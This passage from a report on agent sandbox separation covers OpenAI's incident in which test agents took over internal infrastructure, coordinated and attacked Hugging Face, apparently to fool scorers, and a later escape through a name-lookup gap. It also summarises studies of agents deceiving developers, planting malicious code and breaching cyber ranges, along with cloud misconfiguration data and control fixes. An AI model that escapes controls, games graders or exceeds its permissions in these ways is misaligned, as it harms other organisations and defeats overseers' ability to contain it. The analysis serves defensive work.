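| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

Identity calls are a useful signal because a package service should make only a few, and the same few every day. AWS and Google Cloud record some of them in their default audit logs. Elastic explains that such logs matter when an intruder takes over a worker because the commands can appear to come from a legitimate service account, so only the account's behaviour is unusual. Elastic sells software to detect this, but the timing at OpenAI supports its argument.

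Responders began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert, and most of the escalation that OpenAI lists for the day happened in between. At first, nobody knew that the activity was connected to Hugging Face, which had disclosed the intrusion three days earlier.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. In the first hours of that day, its responders shut down six pods that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories. They also began rebuilding the whole cluster.

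### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which ran the tests and had reasons to present its response and products favourably. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

The Hugging Face half has stronger support. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked the intrusion to OpenAI, and wrote that it did not know which model was responsible. When the companies compared their findings, OpenAI had found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

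There is also outside evidence for the flaws in Artifactory. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, points out that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

No other company has its own records of what happened inside OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. OpenAI's description is plausible, partly because it is so unflattering, but it does not list the permissions of Artifactory's cloud roles. Other operators therefore can't tell whether narrower roles would have stopped the agents at the package service, as narrow machine credentials stopped one agent at Hugging Face.

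### Repairs to the boundaries

OpenAI made some changes on 20 July and described others as still under way in its technical report:

| What the agents had reached | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|
| The machine under a sandbox | High-risk or untrusted model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| The internet, through a supporting service | Separate network controls at the sandbox and across the cluster |
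| Artifactory | Removed from the research container environment, with the remaining services isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Public load balancers | A block on creating any that face the internet |
| The network around the research environment | Controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries |
| Identity and cluster management | Standard monitoring of identity, network and control-plane activity |

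The block on load balancers and the controls on network boundaries most directly concern management access. They are meant to keep working even after an agent has taken over a service, because they restrict what a compromised service can do. The sandbox and network changes make a takeover less likely. OpenAI says it designed the new system on the assumption that any single workload, service or machine could be compromised.

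Two network layers help only if one fault cannot disable both. A sandbox firewall and a cluster firewall that take their rules from the same service would fail together if an agent took over that service. OpenAI calls for independent controls and warns that models may attack the controls.

Hugging Face closed the routes that had let datasets run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened admission controls, which are rules, like those in Agent Sandbox's policy, that can refuse an unsafe pod even when the requesting account has permission to create pods. Serious alerts now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

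### The gap in September

The new boundaries soon failed in one place when an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service on 20 September, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The task involved searching the web, and OpenAI had routed the agent's traffic to a stored, offline copy. The agent found a gap in the filtering of name lookups, which had also been the weak point in AgentCore's sandbox mode.

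According to IANS, OpenAI said its argument that the training run was safe had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. The company stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Neither IANS nor later reports describe the agent using a management API, though with internet access it would have needed only a credential to use one.

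OpenAI resumed work on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During the pause and afterwards, it used its strongest models to attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, lists findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. These results are a good reason not to rely on a virtual machine alone.

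In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now combines sandboxes with model training, blocking safeguards and monitoring. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the document, reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI cuts the connection in both the network and the cloud infrastructure, so an agent that got past one barrier should still meet the other. OpenAI concedes that it cannot guarantee that these boundaries will hold against more capable models.

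OpenAI has therefore built a faster way to stop its agents. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网, the infrastructure that runs the models carries out the order, so individual research projects do not have to build their own off switch. Stopping the output also does not depend on the code in an agent's sandbox. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops.

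The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop a job, and on 19 July the problem was the hours that passed before that decision. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts from its model monitoring to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

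## Measurements: how often agents overstep and how often the path is open

OpenAI's incident proved that agents can take over parts of the infrastructure they run on, but one incident can't tell another company how likely that is on its own systems. For a single run, the likelihood is the product of two rates:

P(access) = P(overstep) × P(open path | overstep)

Agents can be measured on how often they try to go beyond their task and how often they succeed when they try. Training and prompts mainly reduce the attempts, while separating the runtime from the infrastructure APIs reduces the success rate. Researchers have measured parts of both, mostly under conditions unlike ordinary use.

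### Overstepping during OpenAI's tests

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a rough figure for how often agents overstep. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests. About 1,200 of them used the message board that agents had set up in the package service, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. That is between 1% and 4% of all the agents, but more than half of those that used the board.

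One agent started the main board, and others found its messages and took up the work, so the 700 agents did not each decide independently to attack another company. Least privilege would not have stopped them from communicating, because permission to install packages was enough to leave messages.

METR's researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, all from agents that had used the board, so they could not compare these agents with the majority that never used it. The three researchers had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

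The agents' behavior seems to have depended heavily on their tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the tests were scored, since an agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling the scorer.

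OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents began to probe their surroundings more often. A company whose agents have short, achievable tasks should expect less of this behavior. But a missing file or broken tool can make a task impossible by accident, and OpenAI says it cannot catch every such fault in its own training.

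### The hundredfold fall

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and harness from its products. The product versions could reduce the model's tendency to compromise such infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

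OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It doesn't report the number of runs or the starting rate, and it credits the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also sells both products. The true effect may be smaller than reported, but even a tenfold reduction would be a good reason to write careful instructions and train models to follow them.

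Such a fall would not make a boundary unnecessary, because companies run agents in large numbers. If each run has a probability *p* of overstepping and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* runs oversteps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

OpenAI has not published *p*, so the table assumes 3%, which is within the range METR's figures suggest, and then a hundredth of that.

| Runs | At least one oversteps, at 3% per run | At least one oversteps, at 0.03% per run |
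|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Better prompts help a lot at a company with a hundred agent runs a year, but a company with ten thousand should still expect an agent to overstep, and needs to decide beforehand what its agents can reach. Real runs also aren't independent, since one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others, as in the message board example.

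The improvement also depends on using the right prompt. OpenAI left that prompt out of the July tests, and an attacker who injects an instruction is trying to override it. If an agent's role has no permission to edit firewall rules, the cloud rejects the request whatever the prompt.

OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks tool calls needing elevated permissions. On runs from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, since an attack takes many steps and a single flag could end it. But OpenAI picked runs it already knew were harmful, so the test can't show how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work.

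### Two different rankings of the same models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured overstepping in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity test and recorded whether it attacked anything outside the test. Language models simulated every other person and system, so nothing real was at risk. To see what the model would attempt, AISI switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

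Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations. It invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that it behaved this way more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

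OpenAI, by contrast, describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its safety overview for Astra cites a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks.

Both findings could be correct. Security tests invite a model to attack things and most work does not, so a model might behave better on ordinary tasks and worse on security tests. A more capable model may also attempt attacks that a weaker one would not think of. A company therefore can't assume that one published figure for a model applies to its own agents.

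Agents overstep much more often when someone sets out to mislead them. In Anthropic's exercise with AWS credentials and in the DelegateGuard study, the models went along with the attack more than 90% of the time. The researchers designed these attacks to work, so the results measure how often agents comply once a good attack reaches them, but not how often agents face such attacks.

### Zero Energy

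An agent that oversteps also has to find an open path. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose design had been through threat modelling and a security review. AISI had not planted any attack routes in it.

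GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, failed every time.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have noticed the attack and stopped it, but it would have needed to act quickly. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. On 19 July, OpenAI took slightly longer than that run to stop the tests after its first alert.

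Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a small sample, but it makes a true success rate below about 74% unlikely on this network. It is much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI repeated the test on only one. Zero Energy also represents a company's network, which differs in many ways from an agent's sandbox.

The speed of the change matters more for the design of a runtime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview, in April, was the first model to complete even AISI's range for a small, weakly defended network. An operator who had tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have found no way in, but would have been wrong to conclude that the network was safe from the next model. Similarly, a sandbox that has held so far may not hold against the next model.

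Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found a less complete jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the same models on attacks against real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Some targets therefore still withstand attack. But operators rarely know which difficulty level their own sandbox belongs to, and that level can change when someone publishes a new flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

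OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own incident and advises against treating any single control as fully robust. An operator can check what an agent could do if each layer failed. If the sandbox fails, the agent gets the host machine's role, so that role should have no management permissions. If the firewall fails, the agent can contact the management APIs, so it should not have access to any credential those APIs accept.

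### Cloud accounts with an open path

The best figures on how often the path is open come from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which draws on data from thousands of Datadog customers that use AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. Companies that pay for monitoring may be more careful than others. Datadog also sells monitoring and security software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting problems. Its figures are true rates with a known denominator, but they cover cloud accounts in general, not agents specifically.

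The median cloud service had 4 serious known vulnerabilities in its third-party libraries in February 2026 and 16 in November. Datadog attributes the rise to AI models that are good at finding flaws. Many of these flaws presumably existed already, but attackers can now read about them.

Datadog has also tracked how many AWS virtual machines require the session tokens of IMDSv2, the safer version of the metadata service. The first two rows below come from the 2023 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, the third from the 2024 edition, and the last from *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025).

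| Year | Share of all machines that require tokens | Average share within each organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | 11% |
| 2023 | 21% | 25% |
| 2024 | 32% | 47% |
| 2025 | About half | Not given |

The figures in the second column are higher because they weight every company equally, whether it has ten machines or ten thousand. The gap suggests companies with many machines are slower to change. Older machines also lag.

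The 2026 edition has no new figure. In the latest data, from a year earlier, about half of the machines still accepted requests without a token, six years after AWS introduced the safer version. An outsider would also need a flaw in a program on the machine, and the machine would need a role worth stealing, so this doesn't measure how many machines were open to attack. The figure hardly matters for an agent that can run its own code, because the agent can get a token anyway.

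Datadog also found that 14% of organisations in 2026 ran virtual machines in the AWS account that manages all their other accounts, up from 9% in 2025. Organisation-wide denies, the strongest of the limits described earlier, don't apply in that account, so they wouldn't restrict an agent running on one of those machines. Datadog warns that one compromised program there can lead to the loss of the whole organisation.

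Datadog also counted "data perimeters", rules that accept a request only if it comes from a trusted account or network. These rules make stolen credentials harder to use elsewhere.

| Where the rule is set | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 40% | 55% |
| On storage buckets | 33% | 47% |
| On private endpoints | 13% | 19% |
| Across the organisation, for identities | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Across the organisation, for resources | 0.1% | 0.4% |

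The 55% is generous, because Datadog counts any policy that contains one of a list of conditions, so a company with a single protected bucket would qualify. The 2.3% could be misread as the share of companies with any organisation-wide rule, but Datadog counts only rules that use one of those conditions. A company may well have a rule that stops agents from editing roles and still not be counted. 96% of the organisations already use the AWS feature that makes such rules possible, so most could add one without reorganising their accounts.

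Old credentials are common too. The share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, and the share rose similarly for Google Cloud service accounts. Such keys can end up in forgotten files, which is where the PocketOS agent found its token. Deployment pipelines are especially worrying because they usually have broad permissions. Among organisations that deploy through GitHub Actions, a pipeline service, 24% of those on AWS and 65% of those on Google Cloud used only long-lived credentials to do so.

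Workload identities with too many permissions are harder to count, because a dangerous permission can look harmless. Tafani-Dereeper cites AWSMarketplaceFullAccess, a ready-made AWS policy whose name suggests only access to a software marketplace. Anyone with this policy can start a machine, give it a privileged role and become an administrator of the account. This is the "create a runtime" path from the earlier graph, and a survey that looked only for permissions to edit roles would miss it. Datadog's 2026 edition does not estimate how many workload identities have such a path.

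### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of incidents comes from Cyera, a data security company. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records, dated September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, the security press, research and online forums. They used Claude to clean the records, pick out damage caused by agents and group it, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, they say, an AI system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

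The numbers don't quite fit together. Elsewhere in the same article, the 188 are cases that involved production environments, which is a different test. The categories add up to 218:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weak access control, bypassed guardrails or escalated privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or vehicles | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records | 23 |
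| Financial loss | 19 |

The first category is the most relevant to separation. In one case, a user reported that Claude Code had created an unauthorised Google Cloud project with billing. This was a control-plane action, but Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that its exact trigger is unclear. Other cases, such as robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, do not involve cloud permissions.

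The review also missed some errors. The article says that PocketOS permanently lost some of its recent data, but Railway had recovered the data a month before the article appeared. Since one of the best-known cases is out of date, the obscure ones warrant some caution, especially those that rest on a single user's complaint.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, but the number rose sharply from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but more agents would produce more incidents even if each agent had become safer, and press interest in the subject grew over the same period. They also believe that companies don't disclose many incidents, which would make the true number higher. Dividing 188 by 7,246 doesn't give the rate at which agents overstep, because the 7,246 are published reports about AI incidents and exclude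 all the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Another security company, Adversa AI, counted nine documented cases in 14 months of coding agents destroying data. Cyera's collection has 65 deletions over a little more than twice as long. Most of the difference probably comes from what each company chose to include. Adversa AI estimates that users had switched off the safety settings in perhaps half of its cases, but nine is too few to generalise from.

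### The missing comparison

None of these sources measures both rates for the same agents. AISI and OpenAI measured behaviour in security tests, and Datadog measured cloud settings whether or not agents were involved. Cyera counted cases of harm but not the total number of runs. An operator can't multiply a rate from one source by a rate from another, because the two aren't independent. An agent that oversteps will look for accounts with an open path, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

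They also don't report what share of deployed agents could change their own permissions, network rules or logs, or how often agents use permissions that their tasks don't require. The kind of graph search described earlier could measure the first if it were run across many companies' accounts. Audit logs could measure the second, but many companies have not turned on logging for the data events this would need.

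None of these studies compares the same agents in separated and unseparated runtimes, so the most useful figure, the effect of separation itself, is missing. The closest evidence comes from Hugging Face, where a narrow credential stopped one agent and a broad token let another into other clusters. But the two agents used different models, and nobody had assigned the credentials at random.

A company could set up a proper comparison without much difficulty. It would give the same model the same tasks, including some impossible ones, in an empty cloud account. A random half of the runs would use a role that can edit its own limits, and the rest would use one that can't. The company would count attempts to overstep as well as successes, because separation might prevent most successes without reducing attempts. The test would also have to include indirect routes, such as a shared package service,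 since testing only direct permissions would make separation look more effective than it is.
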